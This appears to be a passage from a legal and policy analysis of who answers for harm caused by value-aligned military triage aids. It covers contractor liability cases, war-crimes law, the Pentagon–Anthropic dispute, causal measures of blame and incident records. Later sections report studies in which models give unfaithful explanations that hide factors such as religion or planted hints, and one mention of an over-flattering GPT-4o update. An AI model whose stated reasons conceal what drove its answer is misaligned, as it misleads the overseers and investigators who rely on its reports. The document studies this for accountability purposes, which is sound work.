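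This would suit many cases in which a weapon follows a reasonable profile and still kills the wrong people. The victims' families would not need to find out which officer approved which setting, and the state would have a financial reason to test its profiles. A rich state might simply budget for the deaths, which is one reason to keep criminal law for people who knowingly choose an unlawful profile.

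No such system exists yet, and whether one would help the family in the two-casualty case depends on its scope. The 2016 proposal might help them if ranking the fighter second because of his side counted as a serious violation. The 2022 proposal would not help them, because he was not a civilian.

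## The developer who builds the aid

The developer decides which attributes people can set. The authority could approve a weight on affiliation only because a developer had built a setting for it. If the aid has a setting for affiliation but none for a patient's chance of survival, a commander cannot tell it to count that chance. An officer who sees affiliation listed alongside urgency and risk aversion may also assume that someone has checked whether it should be counted.

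The developer also chooses how to turn people's answers into numbers and which language model to build on. The model's own values determine whatever the profile leaves out, and a commander can't see them on the settings screen. The developer is usually the only one with test results. The same setting can work well on one model and not at all on another, so a customer who hasn't seen the results can't tell whether it works on the one they bought.

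In DARPA's program, some companies measure the attributes and others build the algorithms. Each could test its own part properly and assume that another had tested the combination. The company that delivers the finished aid is the obvious one to test the combination.

### Whether a setting passes responsibility to the customer

If the enemy fighter's family complained, the developer would probably reply that the customer chose the weight. New York's highest court accepted a similar reply in *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999). A reversing school bus had hit a driver in a bus yard, and the bus company had chosen not to buy an optional reversing alarm. The court held that a manufacturer may leave such a choice to the buyer if the buyer knows the product well and knows the option exists, the product is reasonably safe without the option in some normal uses, and the buyer can weigh the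 risks for its own use.

The ruling covers safety equipment in one state, but its reasoning applies well to some profile settings. A commander knows far more than a software company about whether medics in a particular valley should stay with their patients or look for more casualties. A developer who explains that setting properly can fairly leave the choice to the commander.

The reply fails if the setting doesn't work. Suppose a commander asks for high risk aversion, but the setting has no effect on the model's output. The model's defaults then determine who is treated first, so the developer can't blame the commander's choice for the result.

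It also fails if the setting, such as high affiliation, has no lawful use with real patients. The developer could easily lock or remove such a setting before delivery. A developer who leaves it in can foresee that someone will use it, and a commander who uses it is also at fault.

### The government contractor defense

An injured person in the United States would normally sue a developer under state law, for negligence or a defective design. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the Supreme Court gave military contractors a defense against many such suits.

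David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off the Virginia coast in 1983 but could not get out and drowned. His father sued Sikorsky, the division of United Technologies that built the helicopter. He argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward, so water pressure would hold it shut. A jury awarded him $725,000, but an appeals court overturned the award. The Supreme Court agreed with the appeals court, by five votes to four, that contractors can have a defense against such suits, but it sent the case back for that court to clarify how it had applied the defense's conditions.

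Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion relied on the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence but not for decisions that the law leaves to officials' discretion. Choosing a military design is such a decision, because it can mean trading safety for combat effectiveness. If juries could make contractors pay for designs the government had chosen, contractors would raise their prices, and the government would end up paying for a decision that nobody can sue it over directly.

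A contractor has the defense if it meets three conditions:

1. The government approved "reasonably precise" specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The contractor told the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The first two conditions limit the defense to features that a government officer considered. Without the third, a contractor could protect its contract and avoid liability by withholding what it knew about risks.

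In the triage case, the person suing might well be a wounded American soldier whom the aid wrongly ranked last. Service members generally can't sue the government for injuries that arise from their service, so the developer may be the only possible defendant.

### Applying the conditions to a value profile

The government contractor defence requires the government to have specified the feature that caused the harm, so precise weights such as "urgency 0.6, affiliation 0.4" may not be enough. Scalia gave the example of a government contract that specifies an air conditioner's cooling capacity but leaves its construction to the manufacturer. State law can still require a safety feature, because the manufacturer could include it and fulfil the contract.

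A list of attribute targets is often like the cooling capacity. If the complaint is that the aid counted affiliation at all, the government ordered it to do so. But the developer may have read the two numbers as targets when the authority meant them as weights, which is enough to reverse the order of the two casualties. If the specifications didn't mention the formula, the developer probably has no defense for choosing it. The developer probably has no defense for the model's default values either. Scalia also considered an officer who orders stock helicopters by model number, and thought the government had no significant interest in how their hatches opened. Similarly, a force that licenses a commercial language model without changes has shown no significant interest in that model's defaults.

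Courts enforce this condition. After Hurricane Katrina, flood victims in New Orleans sued a company that had worked for the Army Corps of Engineers. Judge Jerry Smith of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote that the company had no immunity because the specifications for the work were not reasonably precise.

The government must also have approved the specifications. Justice William Brennan, dissenting in *Boyle*, feared that a "rubber stamp" from an officer who never noticed the defect would be enough. A year later, the Fifth Circuit held in *Trevino v. General Dynamics* that a rubber stamp is not enough. A commander who signs a profile without understanding it may therefore weaken the developer's defense, so developers have good reason to explain their settings.

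A court might well refuse the *Boyle* defense for a setting that breaches the Geneva Convention's rule on triage. The specification in *Boyle* was not itself unlawful, and the defense protects official discretion, which does not include discretion to break a binding rule. An 1804 case supports this view. The Supreme Court made a navy captain pay damages for seizing a Danish ship under orders, because the orders went beyond what Congress had authorised.

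An aid that only partly follows its profile may still conform to the specifications, depending on what the contract requires. Suppose the contract requires the aid to make the choice its profile calls for in at least 85% of test cases, and the aid does so in 86%. The aid arguably conforms even when it gets a real case wrong, because the government accepted that some choices would be wrong. If the contract lists only the targets, each departure from them looks like a failure to conform. Officials should state the required rate separately for each attribute, since a good average across attributes can hide a setting that has no effect.

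To meet the third condition, a developer should disclose how often the aid departs from each setting, which priorities the model applies when the profile gives none, and whether the aid's stated reasons can be false. The developer should also explain any definition that could mislead a commander, such as the definition of risk aversion.

The weakness of this condition is the word "known", because a developer that never tested the model's defaults has nothing to disclose. Brennan objected that the defense would cover even a blatant defect as long as the contractor had missed it. This is a particular problem with language models because many of their faults appear only when someone looks for them. The government can reduce the problem by requiring the tests in the contract.

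### Lawsuits over combat

The Federal Tort Claims Act also bars claims against the government that arise from the military's combatant activities in wartime. Some appeals courts had extended this protection to contractors under military command, even those that ignored their instructions. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that extension in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026).

In 2016, a Taliban operative who worked for a subcontractor of Fluor, a military contractor, detonated a suicide vest at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. Winston Hencely, an Army specialist who had confronted him, suffered severe brain injuries. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise the man as its contract required. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that federal law did not block Hencely's suit against Fluor, because the government had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct he complained of.

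A battlefield setting therefore does not by itself protect the developer of a value-aligned aid. The developer can say that the ranking carried out a military decision if the aid put the friendly soldier first because of the weight the commander gave to affiliation, but not if the aid departed from an approved profile.

Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, warned that Fluor would defend itself by blaming the military, so a jury might end up judging commanders' wartime decisions. His worry applies even more strongly to value-aligned aids, because almost any trial over one would have to establish whether the harm came from the commander's settings or the developer's software. But keeping such cases out of court would also protect careless developers. Congress could still pass a law giving contractors more protection, as it did for atomic weapons testing, according to the Congressional Research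 Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026).

### Developers and war crimes

Prosecuting a developer would be harder than suing one. McFarland and McCormack (2014) asked in *Mind the Gap* whether the developers of autonomous weapons could be liable for war crimes. In a passage reproduced on the legal website Rethinking SLIC, they observed that a highly autonomous weapon could partly or fully replace combat personnel in their traditional roles. Engineers may then make some of the decisions that soldiers used to make, years in advance.

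An engineer may finish the work in peacetime, which complicates liability because a war crime must be connected to an armed conflict. This is not a complete obstacle, since a person can help with a crime before it happens. The mental element is usually a bigger obstacle. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, and the court has declined to accept recklessness instead, according to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025). The statute also requires that people who help with a crime act for the purpose of facilitating it. The UN tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda required only that helpers knew they were assisting a crime.

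Courts have occasionally convicted suppliers. In 1946, a British military court in Hamburg sentenced Bruno Tesch to death because his firm had supplied Zyklon B knowing that the SS was using it to murder prisoners. The court acquitted the firm's gassing technician, Joachim Drosihn, after hearing that he could neither influence nor prevent the supply.

By these standards, a developer might be a war criminal if they learn that a customer is using the aid's affiliation setting to leave treatable prisoners to die, and they keep adjusting the aid for that customer. Leaving the setting in the aid while suspecting that someone may misuse it is not enough.

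### Civilian hospitals in Europe

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A patient injured by a defective triage aid in a civilian hospital will be able to claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. Courts will be able to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and in some technically complex cases they may presume that the product was defective.

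Manufacturers can also be liable for defects that arise after the sale while they still control the product, including defects caused by an update or by a failure to supply safety updates. A hospital that substantially modifies a product can become liable as its manufacturer. Changing a setting that the developer provided would probably not count as a substantial modification, because the developer should have foreseen the change. Free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial aid can still be liable.

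### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Developers who are held responsible for foreseeable misuse will want a way to prevent it. One way is to forbid certain uses in the contract, as Anthropic did with Claude.

The Pentagon asked AI companies to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Anthropic was willing to relax its terms but refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

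On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then had the company designated a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from defense contracts. Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts because the government had relied on two laws.

The court rulings conflict. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation and the wider measures against Anthropic, but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can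 label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) published *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* and predicted that the court would grant it. By then the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, about two months later than planned, according to a BBC report summarised by Jeong (2026) for the South Korean news site iNews24.

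The government's case is partly about democracy. Voters can remove a president but not a software company's chief executive, and a company seldom knows enough about an operation to judge it. After an earlier ruling in the Pentagon's favour, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported. Soldiers could also die if a supplier disabled a system during an operation.

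The case for the developer is that "lawful" is a low standard, because a product can be unfit for a lawful use and the developer often knows this best. An engineer who refuses to certify a bridge for tanks still leaves the army to decide where to send them. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

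Both arguments are sound, but they mostly concern different acts. A company that states its limits before a sale leaves the government free to buy elsewhere, and even Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon could do so. Secretly weakening a system that soldiers already rely on would be much harder to defend. Katsas's reasoning concerned what Anthropic might do to Claude, which is closer to secret weakening, but the dispute began with the company stating its limits.

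The strength of a developer's case for a limit also depends on the reason for it. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was about reliability, which developers know well. Surveillance raises questions of civil liberties that legislatures and courts are better placed to settle. A developer who removes the high affiliation setting from a triage aid has a stronger case than one who limits either of those uses, because the law already forbids using that setting on patients.

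### When the developer can't change the model

President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, restricts what developers can do after delivery. Agencies must ensure through contract clauses that no company is able to "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* describes this as a ban on such changes without the government's prior approval, even for safety reasons. Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.

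Without such a rule, a developer could replace the model after the authority had tested it. The aid might then prioritize different patients for the same profile, and the authority's tests would no longer apply to the aid in use. The rule may change little for developers who hand over a copy of an open model, as the triage researchers' methods would allow, because they can't change that copy remotely anyway.

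A developer who can't change a model can still answer for how they built it, what they tested and what they told the customer. It isn't fair to blame them for not making a repair that the government forbade. But the rule, as described, restricts changes to the system, not warnings about it, so the developer can still report a fault and offer a repair.

Suppose the developer discovers three weeks after delivery that the aid underestimates the severity of abdominal wounds. If the developer says nothing, they share the blame for the patients the aid ranks too low from then on. If they report the fault the same day and send a tested repair, but an official doesn't respond for two months, the official is responsible for the delay. The developer still has to explain why nobody found the fault before delivery.

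## Tracing a bad outcome and dividing responsibility for it

At an inquiry into the enemy fighter's death, the developer would probably say that the authority approved the weight on affiliation, the authority would say that the language model favoured friendly soldiers anyway, and both would say that the medic accepted the recommendation. All three statements would be true. This is the problem of many hands. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) applies the idea to machine learning and quotes Helen Nissenbaum's observation that the most obvious causes of a mishap often "do not converge with its locus of decision making", so the person nearest the harm may have decided very little.

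The strike on the school in Minab has the same structure. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that outdated intelligence, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed (Erfan, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, 2026). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). He may well be right, but that wouldn't settle who is responsible for the earlier failures.

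### Counting the changes

*Responsibility and Blame*, by the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, proposes a way to measure how close each factor came to deciding an outcome alone. It starts with an election that Mr. B wins 6–5, where any one of his six voters could have changed the result. If he wins 11–0, no single voter could have, yet it would be odd to conclude that nobody's vote caused the victory.

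Their solution is to count a factor as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it after some changes to the other factors. Further conditions rule out false causes. The degree of responsibility is 1 ÷ (1 + *k*) for a cause, where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed, and 0 for anything else. In the 6–5 election *k* is 0, so each winning voter has a degree of 1. In the 11–0 election five other people would have to switch sides before one vote could decide the result, so each voter has a degree of 1/6.

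In the two-casualty case, suppose that the profile unlawfully gives affiliation a weight of 0.4 and that the model also overweights affiliation. Either fault would be enough to put the friendly soldier first, but nothing happens unless the medic accepts:

soldier treated first = medic accepts AND (unlawful profile OR faulty model)

Replacing the profile alone would change nothing, because the model would still favour the soldier. The profile could determine the order only after one other change, correcting the model, so its degree of responsibility is 1/2. By the same reasoning, the model's degree is also 1/2. The medic's acceptance has a degree of 1, because refusing would have been enough by itself to change the outcome.

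These figures add up to 2 here, so they are not shares of a whole. A party's figure can also rise when its conduct improves. Suppose the authority sets affiliation at only 0.2 and the model in effect adds 0.15. In the simplified calculation used earlier, the soldier goes first once the weight passes about 0.29, which now takes both faults. Correcting either one would put the enemy fighter first, so the profile, the model and the medic each have a degree of 1, and the authority's degree has doubled even though it chose a milder setting.

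Lawyers face the same puzzle when two causes would each have been enough to produce the outcome. One answer is Richard Wright's NESS test, which treats a factor as a cause if it was a necessary element of some sufficient set of conditions. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares that test with the election-style definition and adds a refinement for what is normal, because people tend to pick out the unusual factor as the cause. Medics routinely accept recommendations, so most people would probably name the unlawful profile first, regardless of the arithmetic.

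### Adding knowledge and duty

In the original case, the medic has the highest degree of responsibility, 1, because nobody else acted between the medic's decision and its effect on the patient. The medic may also have known the least. Chockler and Halpern would expect such a result, since they deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had. They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

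They also define a degree of blame, which takes into account what a person believed before acting. It is the person's expected degree of responsibility across the situations that person thinks possible. In their example, only one of ten marksmen in a firing squad has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

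Some invented numbers show how much this changes the triage case. The medic sees only a name and thinks there is a 5% chance that the ranking is wrong. If it is wrong, accepting it has a degree of 1, so the medic's degree of blame is 0.05. The authority knows that its profile puts friendly soldiers ahead of worse-wounded enemies. It expects medics to accept 90% of such rankings, and it thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has the same fault. Its degree of responsibility would be 1 if the model is sound, 1/2 if the model is faulty and 0 if the medic refuses:

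0.9 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.81

The order has reversed. Investigators could not measure anyone's beliefs this precisely, but they can ask what each party expected to happen, and those expectations may matter more than who acted last.

A developer who never tested the model might honestly have thought a fault very unlikely. This calculation would then assign the developer almost no blame, which would reward people for not checking. In Chockler and Halpern's example, a doctor gives a patient a fatal drug without knowing its side effects. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 when judged by what the doctor believed. A lawyer would argue that the side effects were well documented, and that the court should use the beliefs the doctor would have had after checking the patient's blood pressure.

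A person's duties determine how much checking to expect of them and which of their omissions count. These duties have to come from outside the formula. For example, a legal adviser and a cook may both have failed to read the profile's settings, and either could have warned others if they had read them, but only the adviser's omission counts because reading the settings was part of the adviser's job.

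### What an inquiry needs on record

An inquiry can apply none of this without evidence of what happened inside the aid. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list the records that investigators need when an AI system that acts for a user causes harm. They include the full inputs and outputs, the model version, the random seed, timestamps and a log of changes. A value-aligned aid needs most of the same records and a few more:

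- the version of the profile, how researchers measured and scored it, and who approved it for what use
- the versions of the model and the surrounding software, with the complete instructions the model received
- the facts the aid had about each casualty, and where each fact came from
- the whole output, including scores and reasons, and which parts of it reached the medic's screen
- the alternatives on the screen, and how long the medic took to accept

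Change logs matter because a fault can come from several changes combined. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o, and the new version flattered users excessively. Ezell and colleagues quote the company's explanation that its changes "had looked beneficial individually" but may have caused the problem together. Similarly, a profile and a model that two companies tested separately could cause a problem when used together.

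The records also have to last until someone asks for them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to keep nothing. People may not ask about a battlefield death until months later. By then a supplier's logs may be gone, so an armed force should keep its own, as the Senate's draft law would require for weapons.

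Some of these records are easy to misread. If the medic accepted the ranking after four seconds, they may never have looked at the reasons, or they may have already spent a minute examining both patients and agreed with it. Filler warns more generally against confusing traceability with accountability. Logs help people reconstruct how a system reached an output, but someone still has to judge whose conduct fell short. Investigators also have little practice to draw on. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as nascent.

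### Running the case again

With good records, an investigator can rerun the aid on the same two casualties with something changed. Kitware's *ALIGN* makes this practical by fixing the random seed and having the model always choose its most likely next word, so the same input produces the same answer. A user can then compare two configurations side by side, as in the demonstration with the thief.

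The investigator should first repeat the original run exactly, because later comparisons mean little if the aid no longer produces the original ranking. Some aids, including the voting system that Hu and colleagues built, are designed to give varying answers. For those, the investigator has to run each version many times and compare how often the soldier comes first.

Changing the profile, for example to a high fairness setting, tests whether the authority's choice of profile led to the outcome. *DecisionFlow* (2025) defines high fairness as putting objective need before affiliation. Removing the profile shows what the model does without steering. Correcting the data tests whether a factual error led to the outcome. In the earlier example where the aid underestimated the fighter's wounds, entering the true urgency score puts him first again.

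Changing one thing at a time can badly mislead an investigator when there are two faults. These are the results for the case in which the profile and the model would each have been enough:

| Profile | Model | Who ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Friendly soldier |
| Lawful | Original | Friendly soldier |
| Original | Corrected | Friendly soldier |
| Lawful | Corrected | Enemy fighter |

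An investigator who tried only the second and third rows would wrongly conclude that neither the profile nor the model made any difference. Each fault has a degree of 1/2 because it changes the outcome only once the other has been removed. The investigator can also run the unsteered model, and if it too ranks the soldier first, its defaults are suspect. If no corrected model exists, the investigator could apply the profile with a different model, although that changes much else.

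A single changed ranking is also weak evidence of a pattern. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on pairs of job, loan and university applications that were meant to differ in only one detail. Across 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Nobody could have detected an effect that small from one applicant. An inquiry could use the same method on several hundred past triage cases, swapping the casualties' sides and keeping their wounds the same.

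### Whether stated reasons can serve as evidence

The loan experiment also shows why an inquiry can't rely on the model's explanation alone. In one pair, the model rejected an applicant, citing a high debt-to-income ratio. It then approved an application with identical finances and an added sentence about religion, writing that creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. It didn't cite religion either time. Across the pairs where religion changed the decision, the model cited it as a reason in only 12.4% of responses.

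Researchers call an explanation faithful if it identifies what actually caused the answer. Much of this work studies chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that such text is not sufficient evidence of a model's reasoning. In one experiment it cites, researchers included the answer in a question as a hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The paper adds that other researchers think tests with hints can overstate the problem.

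In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 medical exam questions, each with a hint pointing to a wrong option, to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. Claude acknowledged the hint in about half of its answers, and the other two almost never did. A medic's note of "probably not serious" might act as a similar hint in triage.

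Another way to test an explanation is to delete something it cites and see whether the answer changes. Afolabi and colleagues found that removing one reasoning step changed the answer only about 10% of the time. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six models 150 medical questions and had them name the clinical concepts behind each answer. Removing a cited concept from the question changed the answer in 23.3% of cases.

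These low figures may understate how much the cited concepts matter, because the method, like an investigator who corrects one fault at a time, can miss causes that are each sufficient alone. If a patient has two clear signs of a disease, a model may use both and still give the same answer when either is missing. Bolla and colleagues found that cited concepts mattered less when the answer was right (21.2%) than when it was wrong (39.8%). They suspect that models reach right answers by shortcuts and rationalise them afterwards. That is possible, but easy questions may also contain more clues than a model needs.

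The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helped other models predict the first model's decision in a similar case, using 7,000 pairs of cases covering health, business and ethics. The explanations helped for all 18 models studied, closing between 11% and 37% of the gap between the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and perfect accuracy.

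However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It didn't swerve, explaining that the numbers were equal and that its principle was not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. Investigators who had only the first answer would have recorded a respectable principle and missed the preference for sparing women.

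*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises research showing that a model's reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. This may not help much in triage, because ranking two patients takes much less reasoning than solving a hard mathematics problem.

Developers could measure the problem before delivery. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares how often a model's explanations cite a factor with how much changing that factor affects its answers. If swapping the casualties' sides often changed the ranking but the explanations rarely mentioned sides, the developer would know to warn the customer.

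An inquiry should treat the aid's explanations as hypotheses, as Bolla and colleagues advise. If the aid wrote that it ranked the soldier first because of affiliation, investigators can test that by running the case again. If it mentioned only the wounds, affiliation may still have decided the ranking. Even a false explanation is good evidence of what the medic had been told, and a medic who read a plausible medical reason has a better excuse than one who was given no reason.

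### Who answers first

The table lists who has first responsibility for each of five failures. That party must explain what happened and is the first candidate for blame, unless the evidence points to someone else.

| Failure | Who answers first | When others answer too, or instead |
|---|---|---|
| Mismeasured profile: it misrepresents the people it came from | The developer that measured it | The profile source, if they answered dishonestly; the authority, if it knew the evidence was thin |
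| Unlawful profile: it counts something the law excludes | The configuring authority | The developer, if it offered a setting with no lawful use; the operator, if they knew and complied |
| Unfaithful application: the aid departs from its profile | The developer that delivered the finished aid | The authority, if it knew the error rate and fielded the aid without good reason |
| Wrong input data: the aid has a fact wrong | Whoever had the job of supplying or updating that fact | The developer, if its software misread correct data; commanders who ignored warnings |
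| Acceptance without review | The operator, if they had the information, time and freedom to refuse | Whoever set the working conditions, if they made review impossible |

The profile source is responsible only for giving dishonest answers. In the case with two faults, the authority and the developer are both held responsible first, each for its own fault. The medic is responsible for the acceptance only if a review was possible. If it wasn't, an inquiry that blamed the medic would create a moral crumple zone.

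Dividing responsibility among so many parties may leave nobody with enough of it. Each can blame the others, and the fighter's family may hear five partial apologies and see no one punished. Naumov and Tao study how to avoid this in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025). They count a person as responsible for an outcome if, at some point, that person could have prevented it whatever the others did. Responsibility is diffuse if two or more people meet that test. They prove that when people decide in turn, each knowing the earlier choices, only an "elected dictatorship", a process that always ends up giving one person the whole decision, rules out diffusion. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025), they show that, under the same assumption about knowledge, only an elected dictatorship guarantees that every outcome has someone individually responsible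 for it.

A medic who can always overrule the aid is a dictator in this sense. The medic could have treated the enemy fighter first under any profile, and the authority could not have guaranteed that, so only the medic is responsible. This result is unfair if the medic saw only a name, because the proof assumes that the medic knew what the authority had chosen.

Diffusing responsibility is not always bad, either. Suppose a friendly soldier could go ahead of a worse-wounded enemy only if the medic and a second officer both agreed. Either of them could prevent a wrongful ranking, so both would be responsible if one occurred. The second check makes the patient safer, and it would be perverse to remove it to make blame simpler.

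The worry also assumes that blame is a fixed quantity, so each member of a larger group bears less of it. American law on civil wrongs often rejects this. Chockler and Halpern imagine two people whose rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, when either rock alone would have broken it. Each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, but under joint and several liability the owner can recover the full $100 from one of them if the other can't pay. Moral blame works similarly, since having an accomplice doesn't make a robber less guilty. The authority that approved an unlawful profile is fully to blame for approving it, even if a faulty model would have produced the same ranking. Even where each individual's fault is small, the state may owe reparation.

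Shared responsibility works only if someone enforces it. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* (Holland Michel, 2024) proposes the term "accountability surface" for the degree to which the people involved in using force can be held to account for undue harm. The term adapts "attack surface", the extent to which hackers can get into a computer system. For each new tool, a military should ask whether it will expand or shrink the accountability surface in practice, whatever the military's official rules are. Involving more people doesn't necessarily expand the surface, since it may make it harder for investigators to work out who was responsible.

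Holland Michel thinks that nobody can be blamed for failing to fix a problem that nobody knew about. This is too lenient on a developer or an authority that had a duty to look. Holland Michel's practical advice is better. It is to list the ways that a system and its users might fail before using it, and decide who would be responsible for each failure. The table is a rough version of such a list. An armed force would have to replace "the configuring authority" with a named office, give someone outside that office the power to investigate it, and publish the findings. In late October 2026, almost eight months after the strike on Minab, the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry.
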